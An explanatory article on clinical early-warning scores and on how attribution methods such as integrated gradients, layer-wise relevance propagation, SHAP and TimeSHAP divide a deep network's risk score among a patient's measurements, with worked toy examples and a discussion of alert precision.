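# Explaining deep-learning early-warning scores to clinicians: what the displays show and what they leave hidden

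## Early-warning scores, neural networks and the screens that explain them

An early-warning score estimates how likely a hospital patient is to deteriorate soon. Staff or software recalculate it throughout the stay as new measurements come in. Deterioration here means worsening that ends in an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), organ failure, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, and each study chooses which events to count. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) counted deaths on a ward and direct transfers from a ward to intensive care, and found one or the other in 4.6% of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. A score is meant to identify such patients while there is still time to examine or treat them, or move them to a bed with closer nursing.

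Older early-warning scores are sums that a nurse can do on paper. Many newer ones come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a formula to past patients' records. Some of these use deep neural networks, whose formulas can contain hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers. No clinician can follow a calculation of that size, so developers add a display that ranks or colours the measurements behind each score. The conclusions a clinician can reasonably draw from the display depend on how the score was produced.

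### A score that a nurse can trace by hand

Hospitals in England use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. A nurse records six things: breathing rate, oxygen saturation (how much of its possible load of oxygen the blood is carrying), systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two pressure figures), pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives each one 0 to 3 points, more points the further it lies from the healthy range. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2. Here is the sum for one patient:

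| Measurement | Value | Range on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95 | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | room air | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A total of 5 requires an urgent review, and 7 requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. This patient has just reached the higher threshold. Anyone who doubts the 7 can check how many points each measurement added. If the breathing rate had been 20, the total would have been 5. That change in breathing rate would have removed 2 points whatever the pulse or temperature was.

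Clinicians can trace the points in a score without knowing whether they are right. The Royal College of Physicians' development group looked at the weights in other scoring systems and adjusted them by clinical opinion. The oxygen item records only yes or no. In its COVID-19 advice in *The National Early Warning Score*, the College warns that a patient on oxygen may need rapidly increasing amounts while the score hardly changes. It therefore recommends that a clinician's concern should always override the score. Even when a score is fully transparent, someone has to judge whether it fits the patient.

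### How a hospital record becomes a grid

A neural network needs input in a fixed shape, but a hospital record is a list of events, each with a time, a name and a value. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, divided the last 24 hours into one-hour periods and averaged the values in each. With 27 laboratory tests and 6 vital signs, this makes a grid of 24 hours by 33 features (inputs to the model), or 792 cells. Other developers use larger grids. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, turned 17 clinical variables into 76 numbers for each of 48 hours. Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, used up to 96 hours of 31 variables.

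Most of these cells start out empty. The Danish admissions that Lauritsen and colleagues studied had 39 laboratory measurements each on average, over stays that typically lasted about six days, while the laboratory part of a single 24-hour grid has 648 cells. Developers have to put something in the gaps, and their rules differ:

- Bakumenko and colleagues repeat the last known value. If there is none, they enter a preset "normal" one, such as a heart rate of 86 or a systolic pressure of 118.
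- Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, also repeat the last value, but fall back on the median among the patients in their development data. They let a result for lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, stand for only 24 hours.
- Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, apply the same 24-hour limit and then leave the gap open. Their model consists of decision trees, which can work with missing values.

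Many developers add a mask, a second grid of ones and zeros that marks which values were actually measured, because gaps in the data carry information. Ou and Li point out that the decision to measure something can reflect worry about the patient, and Churpek and colleagues note that staff tend to order lactate and blood-gas tests only for patients who are already getting worse.

Both practices affect how an explanation should be read. A screen that lists "heart rate 86" among the reasons for a score may be showing a value that nobody measured. A model with access to the mask could raise its risk estimate because a doctor ordered a lactate test, whatever the result.

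### How a network turns the grid into a risk score

A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The layers between the grid and the output are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activity in them is the network's internal representation of the patient. A last step converts the result into a risk score between 0 and 100%. During training, a computer adjusts the weights to make the outputs match what happened to past patients as closely as it can.

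Three designs are common, and *Missingness as Signal* (2026) lists all of them among earlier work on intensive-care data. A recurrent network processes the grid one time step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Bakumenko and colleagues built a small one, with a layer of 8 units that covers the 48 hours in both directions, followed by a layer of 16 units. A convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis, each responding to a local pattern, such as a rise in pulse over a few hours. Lauritsen and colleagues used 64 filters per layer, averaged their outputs over time and passed the averages to a final layer. A transformer computes, for each element of the input, how heavily to weight every other element. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for emergency departments.

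In a points score or any other weighted sum, the contribution of a feature is its weight times its value, and that is already an explanation. Hidden layers break this. Take a single hidden unit with two inputs: *a* is 1 if the pulse is fast and otherwise 0, and *b* is 1 if the blood pressure is low and otherwise 0. Let the unit compute

$$h = \max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

A fast pulse alone gives 0, as does low pressure alone, but the two together give 1. The weight on the pulse is always 1, yet a fast pulse changes the output only when pressure is low. When both are present, the weights do not determine how much of the output is due to the pulse. A real network has very many such units, stacked so that the outputs of some are the inputs of others. The conventional networks that Ou and Li tested for comparison had between about 160,000 and 400,000 adjustable numbers. Ou and Li argue that in most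 networks of this kind, the clinical variables can no longer be told apart once the early layers have mixed them.

An attribution is the number a method assigns to a feature as its share of the risk score. Each method is in effect a rule for dividing up a result, such as the 1 in this example, and different rules can divide it differently.

### How often an alert is right

Developers usually report discrimination, which is how well a score separates patients who deteriorate from those who do not. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen observation that was followed by an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that was not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

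This measure takes no account of how rare deterioration is, and on a ward it is rare at any given moment. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know its precision (also called positive predictive value), the share of alerts that an event follows. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the same patients, with thresholds at which most of them, including the three below, caught about half of the events in the next 24 hours. Applied to 10,000 observations, of which about 110 preceded an event, their percentages work out as follows:

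| Score | AUROC | Alerts | True | False | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 330 | 57 | 273 | 5.8 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 600 | 57 | 543 | 10.5 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 890 | 56 | 834 | 15.9 |

NEWS (the version before NEWS2), eCARTv5 (the decision-tree model of Churpek and colleagues) and the proprietary Epic Deterioration Index are not deep networks, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. The AUROCs of NEWS and the Epic index differ by only 0.021, yet their false alarms differ by nearly 300.

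Deep networks also have to predict rare events. The best recurrent networks of Kotula and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.870. At a threshold that flagged 5% of observations, one of them had a precision of 12.5%, or eight alerts for each true case. In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024) studied one English emergency department, where 5% of patients had a critical event. A tree model and a transformer using the same basic set of features had similar AUROCs, 0.90 and 0.93, but their average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 0.39 for the tree model and 0.80 for the transformer.

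These figures depend on the hospitals studied and the method of counting as much as on the score. Across 21 hospitals, Churpek and colleagues measured a precision of 9.0% for eCARTv5, about half the Yale figure, at almost the same threshold. The results also change when patients are counted instead of observations. In the Yale data, NEWS reached 5 at some point in 32% of all stays, or about eight alerted patients for each one who deteriorated. A review by Linnen and colleagues, which *MultiCardioNet* cites, found 4.9 workups per true deterioration for statistical models and 7.1 for points scores.

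Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, link the false alarms of NEWS2 to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings that are usually wrong. At a precision of around 10%, about nine in ten explanations shown with alerts are for patients who have no event within the day. Some of these patients will have avoided an event because staff treated them in time, so precision somewhat understates the value of an alert.

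### What the screens show

The displays fall into two groups that look alike. Feature displays put recorded values or trends beside the score without stating how much each one influenced it. Attribution displays show how much influence is attributed to each input. A NEWS2 chart gives both kinds of information at once, since the points record both how abnormal a measurement is and what it adds to the total. With a neural network, how abnormal a value is and how much it affects the score can differ. A temperature of 38.4 °C can be clearly abnormal and have almost no effect on the score, while length of stay, which is not a symptom, may have a large one.

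The usual feature display plots trend lines for pulse, blood pressure and other measurements over hours or days. The simplest attribution display is a list of top factors. If it gives only names, the reader cannot tell whether a factor such as albumin was high or low, or whether it raised or lowered the score. A signed bar chart puts the features that raised the score on one side and those that lowered it on the other.

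A coloured timeline, a form of saliency map, shows the attributions across the grid. In the version by Lauritsen and colleagues, each of the ten highest-ranked features has a row of dots covering 24 hours, with larger dots for larger attributions. For a patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, the top rows were breathing rate, pulse and albumin. The dots for breathing rate and pulse grew towards the present although the values did not seem to rise, which suggests that the model gave more weight to recent readings.

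Population summary plots pool many patients. Lauritsen and colleagues drew a bar for each feature's average attribution, with a cloud of dots beside it for the individual readings, and included only patients who had the illness. Churpek and colleagues ranked the features of eCARTv5 by a different calculation, and the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours came first. Such a plot shows how a model behaves in general. It is the same for every patient, and the top feature may have played no part in a given patient's score.

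Colours are easy to misread because their meanings differ between displays. On the NEWS2 chart, red marks a measurement that scores 3 points. In Lauritsen and colleagues' timeline, red marks a value in the top 5% for that feature, whether or not it affected the model's prediction. Watson and colleagues use red for text that raised the score and blue for text that lowered it. A low albumin that raised the risk would be blue in Lauritsen's timeline and red in Watson's display.

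An explanation can be judged on two separate qualities. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician expects or what the record later shows. Lauritsen and colleagues checked plausibility by having emergency doctors inspect their explanations. Ou and Li checked faithfulness by hiding inputs from their model, and found that the variables it ranked higher had more influence on the prediction.

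Suppose a network relies on whether someone ordered a lactate test. A faithful explanation would cite the order, but a doctor might well dismiss that as nonsense. The doctor would be satisfied by an explanation that cited a high lactate value, even though it would misdescribe the model.

### Four questions a clinician may bring

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that used a points-based score. The interviewees wanted a prediction model to show trends and the size and direction of each factor's effect, and to help them work out why a patient was getting worse. These requests are easy to confuse with one another. Four questions underlie them and most uses of an explanation screen, and each needs a different kind of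 evidence.

To tell what is abnormal in a particular patient, a clinician needs recorded values, normal ranges and the patient's own history. One doctor in the Brisbane study called the trend "the biggest thing", because a fast pulse is usual for some patients but new and worrying in others. A feature display can show all of this without any attribution.

Attributions address a question about the model, namely what moved its score. For the patient with a NEWS2 of 7, the points fully explain the score. For a neural network, the explanation depends on the attribution method and how faithfully it reflects the network.

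An attribution does not identify what is causing a patient's illness. Suppose low oxygen saturation raised a patient's score more than any other input. The patient may have pneumonia or a clot in the lung, or the oxygen mask may have slipped, which is the sort of simple fault that nurses in the Brisbane study wanted their colleagues to look for first. The attribution would be the same in each case, because a model can predict well from saturation without distinguishing between these causes. Blythe and colleagues state that most risk prediction models cannot give causal insight, which requires different assumptions and a different theoretical framework.

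The last question is whether the model is wrong this time, and an attribution can give some help with it. Clinicians in the same study described a single mistaken breathing rate that set off an unnecessary alert, and a display with breathing rate at the top would send a nurse back to count again. A doctor who knows that a patient's systolic pressure normally sits at 95 could discount an alert that rests on a reading of 89. In both cases, the clinician catches the error by knowing or checking something outside the model. If the decisive fact is missing from the grid, ranking what is there will not reveal it. If the inputs are correct but the network has combined them badly, the attribution method divides up the mistaken score just as it would a sound one, and the bars can look equally orderly.

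## How attribution methods divide a risk score among a patient's measurements

Attribution methods differ most in how they treat measurements that affect the risk score only in combination. A two-input model is enough to show this, and its attributions can be worked out by hand.

Let *b* be 1 if a patient's breathing rate is abnormal and 0 if it is normal, and let *l* be the same for lactate. The model computes the score

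$$f = b + 2\max(0,\; b + l - 1).$$

It then subtracts 2 to get the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of deterioration (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not). The formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{log-odds}})$, a common last step in neural networks, turns the log-odds into a risk. Only four kinds of patient are possible:

| Breathing | Lactate | Score *f* | Log-odds | Risk |
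|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| normal | abnormal | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| abnormal | normal | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| abnormal | abnormal | 3 | 1 | 73% |

The score to explain is that of the patient in the last row. Abnormal breathing alone raises the score by 1, and abnormal lactate alone leaves it unchanged, but together they raise it by 3. Breathing accounts for 1 of those points whatever the lactate is. The other 2 come from the hidden unit (the term with the maximum), which is active only when both measurements are abnormal. The methods differ in how they credit these 2 points.

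Most methods also need a baseline for comparison, which here is the normal patient in the first row. A different baseline would give different attributions.

### Using the slope of the score

A network has no single weight for each feature, as a weighted sum does, but it does have a gradient: the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient times input puts this slope in the place of the weight:

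$$A_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature *i* and $A_i$ is its attribution. For the patient with two abnormal measurements the hidden unit is active, so the slope is 1 + 2 = 3 for breathing and 2 for lactate. Both values are 1, which makes the attributions 3 and 2. They sum to 5, although the score is only 3.

The excess arises because the slope at the patient's own values is steeper than the average slope between the normal patient and this one. The method can also make the opposite error and give a measurement too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it alone produced the score. Similarly, if a risk model's score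 levels off at high lactate values, a very high lactate would get no credit for raising it.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the patient $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the toy model, breathing and lactate both equal α along this line, and α runs from 0 to 1. The hidden unit stays at zero until α reaches one half. Up to that point the slopes are 1 for breathing and 0 for lactate, and beyond it they are 3 and 2. The averages are

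$$\text{IG}_b = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 3 = 2, \qquad \text{IG}_l = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 1.$$

These add up to 3, as they must. Each small step along the line changes the score by the sum of slope times step over all the features, and adding up the steps recovers the whole change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. When it holds, "breathing 2" means that breathing accounts for 2 units of the total.

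Integrated gradients has other guaranteed properties. A feature that never affects the output gets zero. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the patient and equal values in the baseline, they get equal shares. If a hospital uses a weighted average of several networks, the attributions for the average are the same weighted average of the networks' separate attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) presents this last property as desirable for voting models.

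Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and too few steps make the total inaccurate. With one step, taken at the patient's own values, the toy model gives 3 and 2 again. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore describes gradient times input as integrated gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero. Five steps give 2.2 and 1.2, and twenty give 2 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Bakumenko and colleagues used 20 steps for their vital-signs network.

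### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It gives the output a relevance equal to the score, shares this among the units of the layer below, and repeats the sharing until it reaches the inputs. Under the basic rule, unit *j* passes to unit *i* below it the relevance

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

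Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to *j*. The fraction is the part of *j*'s total input that came from *i*. A unit that feeds several units above it adds up the relevance it receives from each. Since the fractions for any one *j* sum to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

The toy model's output, *f* = 3, comes from two routes. The direct route carries breathing straight to the output and contributes 1, so breathing receives a relevance of 1. The other route runs through the hidden unit, whose output of 1 the model multiplies by 2, so the hidden unit receives a relevance of 2. The hidden unit had equal inputs from breathing and lactate, so it passes 1 to each. Breathing ends with a total relevance of 2 and lactate with 1.

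That result depends on how the method treats the −1 inside the hidden unit, a constant called a bias that belongs to no input. The calculation above left the bias out of the denominator. Including it lowers the denominator from 2 to 1, and the unit then passes 2 to breathing, 2 to lactate and −2 to the bias. The attributions become 3 and 2, the same as for gradient times input, and they add up to the correct total only if the display also shows the bias's share.

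The question does not arise for Lauritsen and colleagues, because their network has no biases. They point out that without biases, and with zero as the baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic rule all give the same answer. If the −1 is removed from the toy model, this patient's score is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the slopes are 3 and 2 all the way from zero, so methods that use the last slope agree with methods that use the average. The survey by Sarpong and Commey lists gradient times input as complete only for linear models, but the method is also complete for networks without biases.

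Deep Taylor decomposition gives such rules a mathematical basis. It treats the relevance of unit *j* as a function of the activities *a* in the layer below and looks for a root point $\tilde a$, a set of activities at which this relevance would be zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, then splits the relevance into one term per input:

$$R_j(a) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\tilde a} (a_i - \tilde a_i).$$

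Each choice of root point leads to a different sharing rule. With all activities at zero as the root, the result is the basic rule. Lauritsen and colleagues chose two others. Between hidden layers they used the positive-weights rule, which replaces every negative weight with zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j, \qquad w_{ij}^{+} = \max(0, w_{ij}).$$

A unit with two inputs, both equal to 1, and weights of 2 and −1 has an output of 1. If its relevance is also 1, the basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 2 and −1, while the positive-weights rule gives them 1 and 0, so the input that lowered the output drops out of the explanation. Lauritsen and colleagues preferred the positive-weights rule because its explanations are simpler, with each feature either relevant or irrelevant. As a result, their timeline of dots cannot show which measurements lowered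 a patient's risk.

For the last step, from the first hidden layer to the measurements themselves, they used squared weights:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{kj}^2}\, R_j.$$

The patient's value does not appear in this formula and affects the result only through how active the units above it are. If a unit adds breathing and lactate with equal weights, it passes them equal relevance, even when the lactate input is zero and so contributes nothing. A grid cell that holds a filled-in zero can likewise receive relevance.

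More generally, rules that work through the layers can give attributions that depend on how a network is wired, even when the wiring doesn't affect its output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that have the same output for every input. For inputs of 3 and 1, both networks output 1, but the basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in one and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. This counterexample shows that the standard propagation rules do not guarantee equal attributions for equivalent networks, although Sarpong and Commey credit them with doing so.

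### Averaging over every order

A simpler method is to set one measurement at a time to normal and see how far the score drops. For the toy patient, setting breathing to normal takes the score from 3 to 0, a drop of 3. Setting lactate to normal takes it to 1, a drop of 2. The drops sum to 5, more than the score of 3, because both include the 2 points that are added only when both measurements are abnormal.

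Shapley values avoid this double counting. Start from the normal patient, switch the measurements to their actual values one after another, and record how much each switch adds. Then average over all possible orders:

| Order | Breathing adds | Lactate adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| breathing, then lactate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| lactate, then breathing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| average | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Whichever measurement comes last collects the 2 shared points, so on average each gets 1. In general, for *n* features,

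$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The score *v*(*S*) is calculated with the features in *S* at the patient's values and the rest treated as absent. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Removing one measurement at a time uses only one term of the sum, the one in which *i* comes last.

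Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that SHAP values are the only way to write a prediction as a sum of feature effects that has three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the baseline score add up to the patient's score. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if developers retrain the model and breathing now adds at least as much to the score as before in every combination of features, its attribution cannot fall.

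The proof assumes a definition of an "absent" measurement. The toy calculation replaces an absent measurement with a normal value. Lundberg and Lee instead use the average prediction among patients who share the known measurements, then simplify that average by assuming that features are independent. When features are correlated, the two definitions can give different attributions, each the unique answer under its own definition.

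Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. They asked 30 people recruited online to explain a sickness score of 2, under a rule that gives 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1, because it adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second, which averages to 1. The experiment tested whether the values seem plausible to lay people who already understand the rule. It gives no evidence that a doctor could work out an unknown rule from the two values, which in this case don't reveal that a second symptom lowers the score.

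### KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP

Calculating exact Shapley values means finding the score for every combination of present and absent features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. With the 33 features used by Lauritsen and colleagues, and each feature's 24 hours of data included or removed together, this requires about 8.6 billion model runs per patient. Software therefore approximates the values, since the exact calculation would take over three months at a thousand runs a second.

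KernelSHAP does this by regression. It describes each combination by a list *z* of ones (present) and zeros (absent), runs the model on it, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i.$$

The fit gives each combination the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

where |z| is the number of features present. A combination with nearly all or nearly none of the features present counts far more than one with about half of them. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, which forces the fit to match the patient's score and the baseline score exactly. For the toy patient this fixes the baseline term at 0 and the sum of the two attributions at 3. Two combinations remain, breathing alone with a score of 1 and lactate alone with a score of 0, and their weights are equal. The closest fit is 2 and 1, which misses each of them by 1.

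Lundberg and Lee showed that fitting to all combinations of measurements yields the Shapley values. In practice, the software samples combinations, so the attributions have sampling error and can vary between runs for the same patient.

DeepSHAP saves time by using the structure of the network. For each small component, it computes a multiplier, which is the attribution per unit of difference from the baseline. It then multiplies these along every route from the output back to an input and adds the products. In the toy model, the sum inside the hidden unit goes from −1 for the normal patient to 1 for the patient with two abnormal measurements. The unit's output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is one half. Multiplying this by 2 gives 1 for breathing and 1 for lactate. The direct route adds another 1 for breathing, so the attributions are again 2 for breathing and 1 for lactate.

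DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values, as a small change to the model shows. Let the hidden unit be max(0, 2*b* + *l* − 2). All four patients in the first table keep the same scores, so the Shapley values relative to the normal patient stay at 2 for breathing and 1 for lactate. The sum inside the unit now goes from −2 to 1, so the multiplier is one third, and DeepSHAP gives breathing 2.33 and lactate 0.67. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks made of weighted sums and max(0, ·) units, given a single fixed baseline. This network fits that description, but its DeepSHAP values differ from its Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee present DeepSHAP as a fast approximation.

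Integrated gradients also gives 2.33 and 0.67 for the altered model. It uses the score at values between 0 and 1, where the two versions of the model differ, although no patient in this example can have those values. Shapley values with the normal patient as baseline use only the four scores in the table. Neither answer is a mistake. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the input that equals 1, because that input sets the score at every point on the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues were proposing integrated gradients, but they concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

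### Adding the hours: TimeSHAP

When a score is based on a day of measurements, an explanation may also need to show when each one mattered. The original KernelSHAP explains a single list of inputs. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of earlier hours, and if the software alters only the latest measurements, the explanation leaves out everything in that summary. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that an earlier study of deaths in intensive care did this. Their method, developed to explain a model that detects bank fraud, alters the whole sequence.

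Let *X* be the patient's grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each hour, and let *B* be a grid of the same size filled with average values. As before, *z* is a list of ones and zeros, and $D_z$ is the matrix with this list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. TimeSHAP builds the altered grids as

$$D_z X + (I - D_z)B \quad\text{(features)}, \qquad X D_z + B(I - D_z) \quad\text{(hours)},$$

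where *I* is the matrix with ones on its diagonal. The left-hand formula replaces entire rows with average values, for example every breathing rate of the day. The right-hand one replaces entire columns, for example everything recorded at 3 a.m. From there the calculation is the KernelSHAP regression. A third version switches individual cells, such as lactate at 3 a.m.

The toy model can be spread over two hours by letting the direct route read breathing in the earlier hour and the hidden unit read both measurements in the latest hour:

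$$f = b_1 + 2\max(0,\; b_2 + l_2 - 1).$$

For a patient whose measurements are abnormal throughout, with the normal patient again as baseline, the attributions are:

| | Earlier hour | Latest hour | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lactate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column and the bottom row come from separate calculations. They equal the sums of the cells here, but not in some other models. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 only if breathing is abnormal in both hours and lactate is abnormal in the latest one. Each of those three cells gets one third of the credit, so the two breathing cells together have two thirds. When the calculation switches whole features instead of cells, breathing and lactate are equally necessary, so each gets one half. The cells in a row of a TimeSHAP heat map therefore may not add up to the bar for that feature.

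A 24-hour record has about 17 million combinations of hours. Bento and colleagues reduce this number by merging the oldest hours into a single item. Their algorithm moves back from the latest entry and at each point splits the record into an older and a newer block. Exact Shapley values for two blocks take only four model runs. The algorithm merges the older block once its attribution falls below a chosen threshold. If this merges the oldest 14 of 24 hours, 2,048 combinations remain. The attribution can be small because the model makes little use of old data or because effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the fraud data, merging shortened the sequences that the model flagged to about a tenth of their length.

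Cells need heavier grouping, so the algorithm first finds the most influential features and hours, then gives separate attributions only to the cells where they cross. In the illustration by Bento and colleagues, this reduces the 600 cells in a grid of 10 features and 60 events to 13 items, 6 of them single cells. The remaining cells share attributions, so a strong effect of one reading in an otherwise unremarkable hour may not appear separately.

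Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury*, applied TimeSHAP to an intensive-care patient who had a predicted risk of 89.6% and later developed kidney injury. Data from more than 10 hours before the prediction had almost no influence. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, had the largest attribution overall. Among measurements at particular hours, creatinine and carbon dioxide pressure stood out 7 hours before the prediction, and breathing rate and urine output 3 hours before it. The model's own matrix of influences between time steps also had high values at those hours. Nie and colleagues take this match as proof that the model identifies causes, but it covers one patient, and both calculations describe the model, so neither can establish what injured the kidneys.

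A clinician may want to know why an early-warning score was high at noon as well as why it is high now. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction at every time step. The adapted method explains each prediction using the data available up to that moment.

### What each method needs

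In the table, "outputs" means the method only has to run the model on altered records. The other methods need access to the model's internals. The attributions are for the original toy model, with the normal patient as the baseline.

| Method | Breathing, lactate | Attributions sum to | Work for one explanation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, 2 | no fixed total | one pass forward and one back | gradients |
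| Integrated gradients | 2, 1 | change from baseline | 20–300 such passes | gradients |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 2, 1 | the score, if biases get no share | one pass forward and one back | weights and activity of every layer |
| Removing one feature at a time | 3, 2 | no fixed total | one run per feature, plus one | outputs |
| Exact Shapley values | 2, 1 | change from baseline | 2ⁿ runs for *n* features | outputs |
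| KernelSHAP | 2, 1 | change from baseline | as many runs as the developer samples | outputs |
| DeepSHAP | 2, 1 | change from baseline | about one pass forward and one back per baseline | every layer |
| TimeSHAP | 2, 1 | change from baseline | as KernelSHAP, after grouping | outputs |

The amount of computation matters most when a display shows individual hours. For the 792 cells in the grid of Lauritsen and colleagues, exact Shapley values would take 2⁷⁹² runs, a number with 239 digits. Integrated gradients needs the same number of passes for 792 cells as for two. Bakumenko and colleagues list as drawbacks the computation SHAP requires on long sequences and the separate rules relevance propagation needs for each type of network. Integrated gradients needs no such rules. Transformers also produce attention weights without extra computation, but these have none of the guarantees above.

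Producing an explanation requires some access to the model. Bento and colleagues wanted a method that works when a company can only send data to a model and get back a score. A hospital could likewise use KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP on a proprietary score if the vendor lets it submit altered records. Staff who can see only the score cannot run any of these methods themselves.

### Log-odds behind the bars, a percentage on the screen

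Developers usually compute attributions on the log-odds, or a similar quantity, just before the model converts it to a probability. Lauritsen and colleagues, for instance, start their relevance calculation from the values that feed into this conversion. Up to that point the last layer is a weighted sum, so contributions add. The conversion is nonlinear because a probability must stay between 0 and 100%. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a patient from 12% to 27%, or from 27% to 50%, but only from 88% to 95%. In each case it multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

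The toy patient's attributions of 2 for breathing and 1 for lactate therefore have no fixed equivalent in percentage points. The risk rises 61 points, from 12% to 73%. A display that applies breathing first raises the risk to 50%, so it credits breathing with 38 points and lactate with 23. One that applies lactate first credits lactate with 15 points and breathing with 46. The log-odds attributions are the same in either order. They also explain only the rise from the baseline of 12%, so a screen that shows "73%" above two bars but not the baseline omits part of the sum.

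A developer can also apply the methods to the probability. The attributions then add up to 61 percentage points, which is easier to read, but the split changes. Although Shapley values and integrated gradients agree exactly on the log-odds, here Shapley values give breathing 38 points and lactate 23, while integrated gradients gives them 39 and 22. Near 0 or 100%, small changes in any measurement barely change the probability, so gradient times input gives small values even to decisive measurements.

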